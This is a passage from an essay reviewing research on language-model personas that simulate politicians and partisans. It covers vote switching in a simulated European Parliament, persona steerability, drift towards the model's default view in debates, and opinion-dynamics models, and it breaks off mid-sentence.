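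Such a persona would be loyal to its group, which is different from being easy to persuade. The researchers chose these speeches because real members often adopt a position worked out by their group's policy experts. Voters also use party cues. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes an American experiment in which party endorsements influenced how much people supported a tax cut or an education bill.

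This explanation doesn't fully account for the members without a group. They had no representative in the debate, so there was no speech of their own to reverse, but their personas switched from FOR to AGAINST slightly more often than ECR's. Some of these personas may have followed the speech of a like-minded group, but losing the cue from their own group can't be the only reason personas switched.

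### Speeches written by the tested model

Llama3-70B wrote the counterfactual speeches and then voted on them, so it may have favoured its own prose. The best available evidence suggests this effect is small. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 trials in which five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. The models generally preferred model-written text. For example, they chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. But models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the general pattern, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6 points.

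The more serious concern is that only the counterfactual speeches were written by a model. If models find model-written prose more persuasive, these speeches may have had more influence regardless of what they argued. This alone can't explain why some groups switched more, because it would affect every persona. But it could explain the difference when combined with the threshold effect, because slightly more persuasive speeches would mainly change votes that were already close.

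The model may also argue better for one side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' views on 145 moral and other contentious questions and then had the models debate them. The models persuaded the judge, another language model, more often when they defended their own view. Since Llama3-70B supports most proposals by default, its rewritten speeches in favour could have been more persuasive than those against. That would help to explain the switches towards FOR in a mostly hostile debate. However, when a different model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as better, so we can't be sure which side the rewriting helped.

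Changing the text given to a persona may change its answers even when the text has nothing to do with the question. *Before You Poll with LLMs* replaced a balanced policy briefing with Wikipedia articles on topics such as pasta and chess. Personas run on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became 0.75 points less hostile to the opposing party on a 0–10 scale. The policy briefing had made GPT-5.1's personas 0.50 points more hostile. The European Parliament experiment had no condition in which only the length or style of the speeches changed.

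### The far left and the models without personas

The far-left personas also switched often, although the models' default views lean left. This alone doesn't contradict the hypothesis. According to the researchers' list of group positions, The Left voted against about a quarter of the proposals, ID against about half and the Socialists against only two. If the models' default vote is FOR, The Left's personas opposed it on more proposals than the Socialists' personas did, but on fewer than ID's.

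Opposition to the default and distance from the political centre therefore predict a similar order of groups, and the experiment can't separate them well. The differences between topics help a little. The Left's personas kept their votes on employment and women's rights, where the group usually agrees with the default, and switched more on foreign affairs. That category has only two proposals, on funding for Ukraine and on EU enlargement, and the real group opposed both. In its best set-up, Llama3-70B had wrongly predicted that The Left would support them. If it made the same error in the counterfactual test, the switches to AGAINST moved The Left's personas towards the real group's position.

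Distance from the centre doesn't always predict movement either. After the policy briefing in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, GPT-5.1's independent personas became 0.69 points more hostile to the opposing party, compared with 0.41 for Republicans and 0.37 for Democrats. This is only a loose parallel, because the question was about hostility and not policy.

The results without a persona are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A model without a persona has no role that conflicts with its default, so if such a conflict made votes easy to change, its votes should have been among the least likely to change. But without a persona, support fell by 11 proposals for Llama3-70B and by eight for Llama3-8B, while support from Llama3-70B's Socialist, Renew and Green personas hardly changed.

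The threshold explanation accounts for this. In the earlier example, the model's leaning alone gave a score of +2, and a Socialist persona raised it to +3. A hostile push of 2.5 would bring the model without a persona down to −0.5, so it would probably switch its vote, while the model with the Socialist persona would fall only to +0.5. An aligned persona would then make a vote firmer than no persona, and an opposed one would make it less firm, even though the push moved the score by the same amount in every case.

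The comparison has weaknesses. In the main Llama3-70B test, the researchers used reasoning for the votes without a persona but not for the votes with one. They used it for both on Llama3-8B, but there the Socialist median would have been zero even if all the group's personas had switched on the same eight proposals.

Models other than Llama also change their positions without a persona. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models about 51 political issues before and after the models read long texts by political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed its position in 27.2% of cases, GPT-5 in 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B in 6.7%. A persona test on any of these models would need its own no-persona baseline.

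All the evidence that personas at the edges switch votes more comes from two sizes of Llama. Qwen would have been a cleaner test. Its votes without a persona did not change, so any switching beyond chance could not have come from a shift in its default votes.

### What survives

The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that, with Llama 3.1, reversing the speeches changed more votes in favour among personas at the edges of the parliament than among those in the centre. Neither floor effects nor noise of the same size in every group can produce that difference. The model's bias may well have contributed by making opposed personas' votes closer.

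The stronger claim, that playing an opposed persona makes a model more responsive to the same argument, remains untested. ID's switches from AGAINST to FOR come closest to showing an opposed persona giving up its position, but they appeared only in the smaller model and could reflect chance or the reversal of ID's own speech. A pull towards the model's default might also have contributed. That pull can't explain why the larger model's far-right personas switched from FOR to AGAINST if they did so on proposals where its default remained FOR, but the published results don't break the switches down finely enough to check.

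## Are opposed personas harder to create in the first place?

Kreutner and colleagues' explanation starts from the claim that language models struggle to play personas that clash with their own bias. We can test this claim without a debate by giving a model a persona and checking whether it takes the assigned position. A model's steerability is how reliably it does this. If a model fails this test with opposed personas, its later vote switching may only mean that it never fully took on the role.

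### Rare personas and opposed personas

An early study seems to show this failure. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked seven models to write statements as people with two traits, such as a political liberal who wants a much larger military. One trait was a demographic label (political, racial or gender) and the other was a stance from Pew Research Center surveys. They called a persona incongruous if survey respondents with the label were less likely than others to hold the stance.

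GPT-4 then labeled each statement as supporting either the assigned stance or the opposite one. The steerability score was the percentage that supported the assigned stance. GPT-4's labels closely matched those of human raters.

The models scored 9.7 percentage points lower on incongruous personas than on congruous ones. The gap was widest for political personas, where the models averaged 75.9 on incongruous personas and 92.5 on congruous ones. GPT-3.5, the most steerable model, fell from 100 to 83.5, and the smallest Tulu 2 model fell from 90.0 to 63.8. When a model failed, it sometimes wrote what a typical liberal or conservative would say, even though the prompt asked for the opposite.

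But "incongruous" here means rare among people, not contrary to the model. Suppose a model opposes a larger military by default. A conservative who wants a larger military is an opposed persona for this model but an ordinary person, so by this result the persona should be easy to play. A conservative who wants a smaller military is incongruous but agrees with the model. The average of 75.9 mixes incongruous personas that oppose the model with ones that agree with it. Most of the far-right personas in the European Parliament experiment were opposed but ordinary, since far-right members are expected to vote against a nature law.

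Liu and colleagues also asked the models the original survey questions without a persona, which comes much closer to testing the hypothesis. The models' own answers explained less than 2% of the variation in steerability across models and stances ($R^2 = 0.018$). Of the two opposing stances on each topic, the models were more steerable towards the one they had chosen themselves in only 51.5% of cases. If opposed positions were much harder to express, this figure should be well above 50%. However, Röttger and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers are a noisy measure of a model's default view, and this noise would hide some of a real relationship.

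The gap between congruous and incongruous personas depended much more on people's views, and tended to be larger for stances on which liberals and conservatives disagreed more ($R^2$ = 0.325). This suggests that the models were following stereotypes about the label more than their own view of the issue.

Training did favour some liberal positions. Llama-based models trained on human feedback (people's ratings of their answers) averaged 90.3% steerability, compared with 81.1% for those trained only to imitate example answers. The feedback-trained models were more steerable towards the view that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society (87.0% versus 71.6%), but not towards the view that it is very bad (76.8% for both groups). But steerability rose by the same 8.8 points for stances favouring a much larger military and a much smaller one. The disadvantage was therefore limited to conservative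 stances on certain controversial issues. The two groups of models were also trained on different data, so we can't attribute the differences to feedback alone. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Large shifts and room to move

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers had four small models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people. They then added "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every description and measured how far the average position moved on axes from −10 to +10.

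With the right-authoritarian label, Llama 3.1 8B moved 2.19 points to the right and 3.20 towards the authoritarian end. With the left-libertarian label, it moved slightly in the wrong direction on both axes. Mistral, by contrast, moved further left (2.18 points) than right (1.18), and Zephyr responded more to the left-libertarian label on both axes.

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, the asymmetry was much clearer in the larger models. Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.67 points right and 7.18 points towards authoritarian, compared with 1.02 points left and 1.90 points towards libertarian. Qwen2.5-72B's shifts towards the right-authoritarian corner were more than three times as large as the 7B version's. If a larger shift means that a role is easier to adopt, opposed personas are easier to create, and the difference grows with model size.

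However, the models started on the libertarian left, so they had less room to move in that direction. A model at −3 on the economic axis is 13 points from the right-hand end and only 7 from the left-hand end. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, call this available distance the steering capacity. They separate a lopsided starting point from resistance that remains even when a model has room to move. If a model is at distance $D_0$ from the end of the scale before the prompt and $D_1$ after it, the share of the available room it has covered is

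$$r = \frac{D_0 - D_1}{D_0}.$$

Miehling and colleagues' own index divides by the length of the whole scale instead of by $D_0$, so a model that starts near one end can't score highly for moving toward that end, however well it follows the prompt.

We can calculate $r$ from the results of Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, format and language for each persona. For every persona, they counted the share of statements on which the model's most likely answer pointed in the persona's direction. Chance is 0.50. The figures for the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, are:

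| Persona and axis | Without persona | With persona | Change | Room covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left, economic | 0.71 | 0.84 | +0.13 | 45% |
| Libertarian left, social | 0.70 | 0.94 | +0.24 | 80% |
| Authoritarian right, economic | 0.29 | 0.77 | +0.48 | 68% |
| Authoritarian right, social | 0.30 | 0.81 | +0.51 | 73% |

The authoritarian-right persona moved the model two to four times as far as the libertarian-left one, but its answers were less consistent. Its final answers were also less consistent in every model except the smallest, which answered at chance whatever its persona. As a share of the distance available, the authoritarian-right persona moved the model further than the libertarian-left one on one axis and slightly less far on the other, so there is little sign that models are especially resistant to opposed personas.

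A simulated vote depends more on the persona's final position than on how far the persona moved the model from its default. An authoritarian-right persona that answers about a fifth of the statements in the wrong direction probably answers others only barely in the correct one. This fits the threshold explanation for vote switching, in which opposed personas switch more because they start closer to the point where a vote changes.

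*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest recent test. It gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, 12 ideological personas and a 70-item questionnaire. The personas were 70 to 250 words long and came in three strengths. The models took on these roles readily. They answered "neutral" 38% of the time without a persona, but less than 2% of the time with the most radical economic-left persona.

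On a scale of 0 to 100, the most extreme economic-right persona moved the models 52.0 points from their starting positions, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 37.8. But the models ended closer to the target with the left-wing persona, 7.9 points away compared with 11.5. Bućan and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry arises because nearly all the models start on the left and have further to go to reach the right.

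Their explanation fits their results on economics but not those on state authority. Without a persona, the models averaged about 56 on a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100). The hardline authoritarian persona lowered the average by about 50 points, 89% of the distance to the end of the scale. The radical libertarian persona raised it by 29 points, only about 67% of the distance to the other end. The authoritarian text may simply have been the stronger prompt. Either way, these models had no general difficulty expressing authoritarian positions.

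More forceful wording didn't always move the models further toward the side they already favoured. Five of the seven were less economically left-wing with the most radical left-wing persona than with the next most radical one.

A strong response to a persona can also be inaccurate, since few real voters would score 6 out of 100 on liberty. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In the survey comparisons, the trained versions responded more strongly to persona details but could match human answers less closely. Adjusting the models' confidence reversed most of this decline, but did not correct their errors in how groups ranked relative to one another. In the European Parliament experiment, the far-right personas opposed more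 environmental measures than the real group did, which may be an example of such an exaggerated response.

### The authoritarian left

The clearest failures in the 2026 studies involve unusual combinations of views. When Debevc and colleagues asked for an authoritarian-left persona, 74% of the economic answers (excluding the smallest model) were left-wing, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, which is about chance.

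Refusals can't explain this, because an automatic check found them in only 0.04% of the explanations the models wrote for these social answers. The models instead answered in the wrong direction. In one case, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. In another, it rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity, which many real authoritarian socialists might also do. Some of the failure may therefore come from how the test scores its statements, a possibility that Debevc and colleagues also raise.

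Opposition to the model's default view can't be the main cause either. The authoritarian-left and authoritarian-right personas are supposed to hold the same views on social questions, so both oppose the default equally. Yet Gemma 3 27B gave authoritarian answers 81% of the time as the right-wing persona and 53% as the left-wing one. The two personas differed in their economic position.

Bućan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to adopt an economic position and a position on authority together. Six of the seven models came closer to the requested position, by 2.7 to 11.4 points on average, when it was libertarian-left or authoritarian-right than when it was one of the less familiar combinations, libertarian-right or authoritarian-left. This evidence is weaker because the average includes the libertarian left, where most of the models already were. The questionnaire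 may also link economic positions to positions on authority.

Some models decline such roles altogether. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports refusals to adopt personas that a model treats as contradictory.

In a parliament, this problem would affect individual votes more than whole parties. The simulated Sinn Féin member who wrongly voted for the nature restoration law may be an example. Opposing such a law is unusual for a left-wing party, so the model may have followed the stereotype.

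### Adopting a role and holding it

All of these studies measure a persona's position when nobody is arguing with it, so they show whether the model has adopted the role, but not whether it would keep that position when someone argues against it.

Two personas can score equally well on a questionnaire and still change their positions by different amounts after reading the same speech. In Li and colleagues' terms, their positions have the same content but different weight.

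A model might easily drop a role if the prompt changes little beyond what it writes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who held that the Sun goes round the Earth. They used truth probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Prompting a model to play such a character changed its statements but had little effect on the probes' estimates. Some kinds of additional training changed the estimates more. If political roles work the same way, a model may keep its default view while playing a persona and return to it later. But the roles in this study were not political, and truth probes may not work for values.

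In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B's answers varied more when its personas opposed its own bias. Its 200,000 personas were on average 0.74 points from their common centre with the left-libertarian label and 2.28 points with the right-authoritarian label. The other details in each description therefore made about three times as much difference to the opposed personas, and a speech in the prompt might affect them more too. The contrast could also be a ceiling effect, with left-libertarian personas having little room to move further in the direction the model already favours.

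In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) consider personas such as a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. They argue that in a long prompt the persona may fade, recent text may outweigh it, or the model may return to the generic answer it learned in training. If recent text outweighs the persona, that would fit general malleability, while a return to the generic answer is a pull towards the default. The paper calls both "context override", which blurs the distinction we need.

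The evidence for this diagnosis is also weaker than the description implies. Chu and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, backstories based on Pew respondents and asked them to predict those people's answers. With ordinary prompting, all three scored exactly 13.8% on politics. This suggests that they gave the same fixed answers whatever the backstory. If so, they never adopted the personas and could not have lost them. In a separate writing task, ordinary prompts produced almost identical scores for congruous and incongruous personas, although those scores measured wording, not stance.

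Chu and colleagues propose a training method to keep such personas stable, but they did not test whether the personas stay stable under adversarial pressure. Like Liu and colleagues, they define incongruity by what is rare among people, so their results don't separate personas that contradict the model from personas that are merely unusual.

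## Do simulated partisans drift towards the model's view in debate?

Simulated debates test whether a persona keeps its position when other agents argue back. Researchers can ask for the position before the first speech and after every round to see whether and in which direction it moves. If personas are pulled towards the model's default view, and not just easy to persuade in general, those that oppose this view should move towards it even when nobody argues for it.

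### Republicans and Democrats in debate

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a language model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat agents. Each story included the agent's positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, which the researchers picked from a 2023 Pew survey as the issues that divided the parties most. They gave another agent only the instruction "You are an American" and used its answers to measure the model's default view.

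The agents spoke in turn. For each reply, the model received the agent's story, the topic and the conversation so far. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers asked every agent to rate from 0 to 10 how serious a problem the topic was. They left these ratings out of the conversation, so agents never saw each other's ratings or their own earlier ones. They ran each debate 40 times with different agents and averaged the ratings.

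The main results come from GPT-3.5. When a Republican, a Democrat and the default agent debated together, the default agent's rating barely changed, and the partisans' ratings moved towards it, mostly in the first round. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republicans moved a long way in that direction. On illegal immigration, it leaned towards neither party, and both partisans moved towards the middle. In a sample debate on climate change, a Republican agent starts by warning that the proposed solutions would cripple the economy. By the end, it is "open to finding a solution that balances both sides", though it still considers illegal immigration more urgent.

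Ordinary persuasion could explain this shift, since the Republicans faced two opponents on most topics. But the partisans moved the same way when the researchers left out the default agent, and Republicans became more moderate even when they debated only each other. They had no Democrat or default agent to persuade them, so this result fits a pull towards the model's default view much better than general malleability. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast the result with human echo chambers, where like-minded people tend to become more extreme.

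The drift could have other explanations. The agents may have started near the ends of the scale, where most random changes would move them inwards, or the models may tend to write conciliatory replies. Either would make all partisans more moderate, whatever the model's default view. With Mistral 7B, however, only the partisan further from the default agent moved noticeably.

The hypothesis predicts this asymmetry, but a drift towards the model's default view that grows in proportion to a persona's distance from it would produce the same asymmetry, even if personas opposed to that view were no more responsive to arguments than others.

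### Changing the model but not the prompts

To test whether the model's bias causes the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the bias by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, and kept the prompts the same. They wrote 10 questions about politics, had the model generate 90 more, and collected 20 answers to each from a Republican agent. They then trained Mistral 7B on these 2,000 answers and reran the debates with the original life stories.

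All three agents, including the one still prompted as a Democrat, shifted towards the Republican view. They rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. When the researchers trained the model on a Democrat's answers instead, the ratings moved the other way or hardly changed.

The default agent's ratings show how far the training changed the model's own view. The table gives its rating at the end of the debate on racism, along with the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

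| Version of Mistral 7B | Default agent's rating of racism | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Lightest fine-tuning on Republican answers | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Heaviest fine-tuning on Republican answers | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| Further training to prefer Republican answers to Democrat ones | 0.4 | 57.0% |

Before this intervention, the evidence showed only a correlation between the direction in which partisans moved and the view the default agent already held. Something else could have caused the movement, such as weakly written Republican life stories or the wording of the topics. Fine-tuning changed the model but left the stories, topics and debate format as they were, so the change in ratings must come from the model. The Democrats moved too, which means the model had not simply become better at playing Republicans. General damage to the model is also unlikely to explain the change,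 since the version whose default view moved furthest lost only 2 points on MMLU.

The experiment provides better evidence about the personas' positions than about their movement during a debate. The agents' ratings shifted as a whole, so the training may have changed their starting positions as well as how far they drifted. The default agent also took part in these debates and ran on the altered model, so it presumably argued for more Republican positions. The Democrats may have been responding partly to those arguments. A cleaner test would leave out the default agent and measure each partisan's movement from its own first rating.

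### Groups that converge on the accurate answer

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar drift on questions with known answers. They used GPT-3.5 to simulate ten agents, each with a name, an occupation, a political leaning and an initial belief. At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reacted. A separate model converted the reaction into a score from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

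The 15 topics included whether global warming is a conspiracy, whether the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and whether the sky is blue on a sunny day. The researchers presented each topic once as a true claim and once as a false one. Two agents started at each of the five scores, so the initial average was 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of disagreement, was 1.49.

By the end, the average was −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones, and the standard deviations had fallen to 0.60 and 0.66 respectively. The agents had moved towards the accurate answer despite their assigned beliefs. Tests with GPT-4, Vicuna-33B and groups of 20 agents gave similar results. Agents that answered the same question ten times without interacting also tended towards the accurate answer, so the drift did not depend on hearing other agents' arguments.

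The drift depended on how the claim was worded. When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, they ended up rejecting the claim, with an average of −1.3. When all ten began by strongly rejecting the claim that global warming is real, the average moved only from −2 to −1.2, so they still denied global warming. The agents started with the same view of the climate in both cases. A tendency to reject claims would have pushed them towards the truth in the first case and held them back from it in the second.

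The researchers then added an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The weak version told agents that they would be less likely to believe contradictory information, and the strong version told them to dismiss it completely. For false claims about science, the final standard deviation rose from 0.27 without the instruction to 0.96 with the weak version and 1.44 with the strong one.

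That last figure is almost the same as the starting 1.49. The strong instruction preserved disagreement largely because it told agents not to change their minds, which is a cruder rule than most people follow. But the instruction did not remove the drift, since the average still fell to −0.78.

### Is yielding to truth the same as yielding to political bias?

Chuang and colleagues could not tell whether agents drifted towards the accurate answer or towards the model's view, because the model also gave the accurate answer without a persona. Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that agents move towards the model's view whether or not it is accurate. Their debate topics don't fully settle this, since how serious climate change is depends partly on facts. Their fine-tuned model is better evidence, because its agents moved away from the scientific consensus on climate change.

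A second fine-tuning experiment had a similar result. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements and estimated the position each conversation tended towards. That position was close to the scientific consensus on questions that have one, such as whether vaccinations are necessary, and closer to neutral on matters of taste, such as whether pizza is better than sushi.

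They then trained five versions of the model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement that the issue is important. Agents told to disagree strongly tended towards disagreement when they ran on the version trained on strongly disagreeing messages. No other model they tested on this topic kept strongly disagreeing agents on that side. The agents had drifted towards the views in the training data, which included misinformation.

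But agents can also reach the truth by moving away from the model's initial answer. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 32 agents on four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, for eight rounds of messages. On mathematics problems with two possible answers, groups that started with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than the reverse. The only "persona" on these problems was a worked solution to some other problem, so an agent's first answer should have been close to the model's unaided one, and a group that corrected itself was moving away from it. In a statistical model fitted to the results, agents with the correct answer also had more influence over others. This looks like persuasion by better arguments rather than a pull towards the default, which would not produce these corrections.

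On political statements, which have no agreed correct answer, majorities in the same experiment moved from left to right more often than from right to left. Most audits find that models lean left, so if the personas were simply drifting towards the model's view, we would expect more moves to the left. One possible explanation is that the personas tended to agree with the statements. One statement was "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", and if many of the others also leaned right, agreement would look like a move to the right. The personas might also have started to the left of the model's default view, so that moving towards it meant moving right.

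Simulated groups don't always agree on the correct answer, even when a question has one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion. In the comparisons that best matched how people and agents took part, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did, but that consensus did not track accuracy. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), politically aligned personas badly distorted political news, so playing a persona can also make a model inaccurate.

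The difference matters for fidelity. A simulated climate sceptic who gives way to good evidence may be unrealistic, but at least has a reason to change. A simulated conservative who moves left while talking only to other conservatives has no such reason, and this second kind of change is the one relevant to the hypothesis about political bias.

### Structured debates with mixed results

Taubenfeld and colleagues relied on agents' ratings of their own views. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) instead had Mistral 7B score what the agents said. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and addressed a specific question, such as whether a city should allow a factory that would create jobs but damage the environment. Most debates ran on Llama 3.2, with ten runs per topic.

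Overall, Republican agents moved closer to a neutral agent, while Democrat and neutral agents stayed roughly where they began. The neutral agent was usually closer to the Democrat than to the Republican. It did not agree more with a partisan that ran on the same model, so the agents probably weren't responding to a familiar writing style.

Several results don't fit a steady pull to the left:

- On gun control, the Republican agent first moved towards stricter laws, then returned to its position and opposed them more strongly.
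- When the prompt announced the closing statement, Republicans moved towards the Democrats at the end. Without the announcement, they continued to the right on every topic except climate change. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from how models write a conclusion.
- The order of speakers changed the average scores on three of the four topics. All agents began further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did, although the difference had mostly gone by the end.
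- DeepSeek-R1 often failed to adopt the assigned politics, and Gemma 7B's neutral agents sometimes took more extreme positions than the partisans.

The most interesting exception is in debates between agents of the same party. As in the earlier study, two Republicans or two Democrats on their own rarely became more extreme. But when a neutral agent joined them, the Republicans hardened their views on illegal immigration, and the Democrats hardened theirs on guns and abortion. If the neutral agent represented the model's default view, adding it should not have moved partisans further from that view. The prompts may be responsible, because they told partisans to try to influence the neutral agent, which gave them a reason to argue more forcefully. In the debates between two Republicans, one typically ignored its persona and took the other side, so some of the moderation there was a failure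 of role-play.

Other simulations have produced more extreme partisans. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes more than 1,000 agents based on real social media users. Agents given more of a user's history behaved more consistently, but they overused partisan hashtags and were more hostile to the other side. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduced an earlier simulation in which agents in a network became more polarized and more like their neighbours. The resemblance between neighbours disappeared when Qwen3.5-4B replaced GPT-4o-mini. These set-ups differ from a face-to-face debate, but they show that simulated partisans don't always become more moderate.

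### Debates with 2026 models

Developers have long since replaced the models in the two early studies. No 2026 study appears to have rerun the debates between Republicans and Democrats while also measuring the model's default view. In the closest study, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) created ten agents with firm views on subsidies for electric vehicles, five in favour and five against. One was a climate scientist who considered the subsidies a moral necessity, and another headed a taxpayers' union and opposed large public spending on principle.

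The agents answered six survey questions after each of 20 rounds, which gave every agent a position from −1 to +1. In a control condition, they answered the same questions without any discussion. All the agents stayed on their assigned side in the control condition, but not always in the discussions:

| Model | Spread of opinions without discussion | Spread after discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
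|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Newer models evidently drift too, and GPT-4.1, an older one, was among those that drifted least. With Claude Opus 5, 20% of agents crossed the midpoint, and the others that left their side presumably ended exactly on it. Agents on this model moved an average of 0.51 points with discussion and 0.26 without. Discussion clearly added to the movement, but the other agents' arguments may not have been the cause because, as the researchers point out, the control condition also removed the step in which agents wrote their own statements.

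Less committed personas, described in one sentence (for example, a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars), gave a different result. On Claude Opus 5, their spread fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it. Repeated questioning alone brought these agents together, much as it did the agents that never interacted in the study by Chuang and colleagues. On GPT-4.1, the same personas moved further apart without discussion, from 0.47 to 0.60. Testing only one of these models, or only one strength of persona, could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about whether debate causes drift.

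These figures measure how close the agents came to one another, not how close they came to the model's default view. Both topics were also economic (the second was a four-day working week), and the main personas had no party labels. Labels could matter, because GPT-4.1's agents polarized when the researchers assigned them to groups by their initial views, with the spread rising from 0.47 to 0.58. The other models' agents moved closer together or held their positions.

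*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied group discussions that were not partisan debates, and compared the majority view at the end with the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The two generally matched in 65–76% of cases, even though the agents had started with different evidence and positions. This is consistent with a pull towards the model's default view, but some matches would occur by chance, and good arguments could lead a group and a single model to the same answer.

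Personas may also fade in long conversations for reasons unrelated to politics. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites a study in which instructions that encouraged debate made personas less stable. If a political persona fades in this way, this would look like political drift even if the model's political bias did not cause it.

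The agents may instead be giving too much weight to their partner's view. In *DEBATE*, agents based on real participants moved towards their first partner's position more strongly than people did. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.34 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the human groups. When the partner holds the model's default view, an agent that follows its partner too readily moves in the same direction as one drawn to the default.

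## Can the pull towards the default be measured?

To separate a pull towards the model's default view from the influence of other agents, researchers fit an equation for how opinions change to many simulated discussions and estimate the weight of each influence. The equations come from opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how opinions spread through groups of people.

### From averaging to a bias term

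Suppose $n$ agents discuss a statement, and each has an opinion between −1 (complete disagreement) and +1 (complete agreement). The list of all $n$ opinions at step $t$ is $z(t)$. In the simplest model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the current ones:

$$z(t+1) = W z(t)$$

$W$ is an $n \times n$ table whose entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s opinion. Each row adds up to 1 and can include a weight on the agent's own opinion. An agent at −1 that gives 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to a neighbour at 0 moves to −0.8. If influence can travel between all the agents, repeated averaging normally leads to consensus.

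Real groups often go on disagreeing. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen explained this by adding an attachment to the opinions people started with, $z(0)$:

$$z(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{avg}} W z(t) + \lambda_0 z(0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{avg}}$ is the weight on averaging and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the starting opinion. The weights add up to 1, and setting $\lambda_0 = 0$ gives DeGroot's model.

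In both models, each new opinion is an average of opinions that group members hold now or held at the start, so no agent can leave the range of starting opinions. Simulated agents do leave it. Chuang and colleagues started ten agents at strong agreement that global warming is a hoax, and the agents ended up rejecting the claim. Under either model, all ten would have kept their starting opinion.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, therefore tested a model with a third influence:

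$$z(t+1) = \lambda_b b + \lambda_{\text{avg}} W z(t) + \lambda_0 z(0)$$

The new part, $\lambda_b b$, is the bias term. $b$ is a fixed opinion that pulls on every agent regardless of its neighbours or starting opinion, and $\lambda_b$ is the strength of the pull. The three weights $\lambda_{\text{avg}}$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_b$ add up to 1.

The equation is easier to interpret as a set of pulls. If we split $\lambda_{\text{avg}}$ into a weight on the agent's own current opinion ($\lambda_{\text{self}}$) and a weight on its neighbours' average opinion ($\lambda_{\text{neigh}}$), agent $i$ moves by

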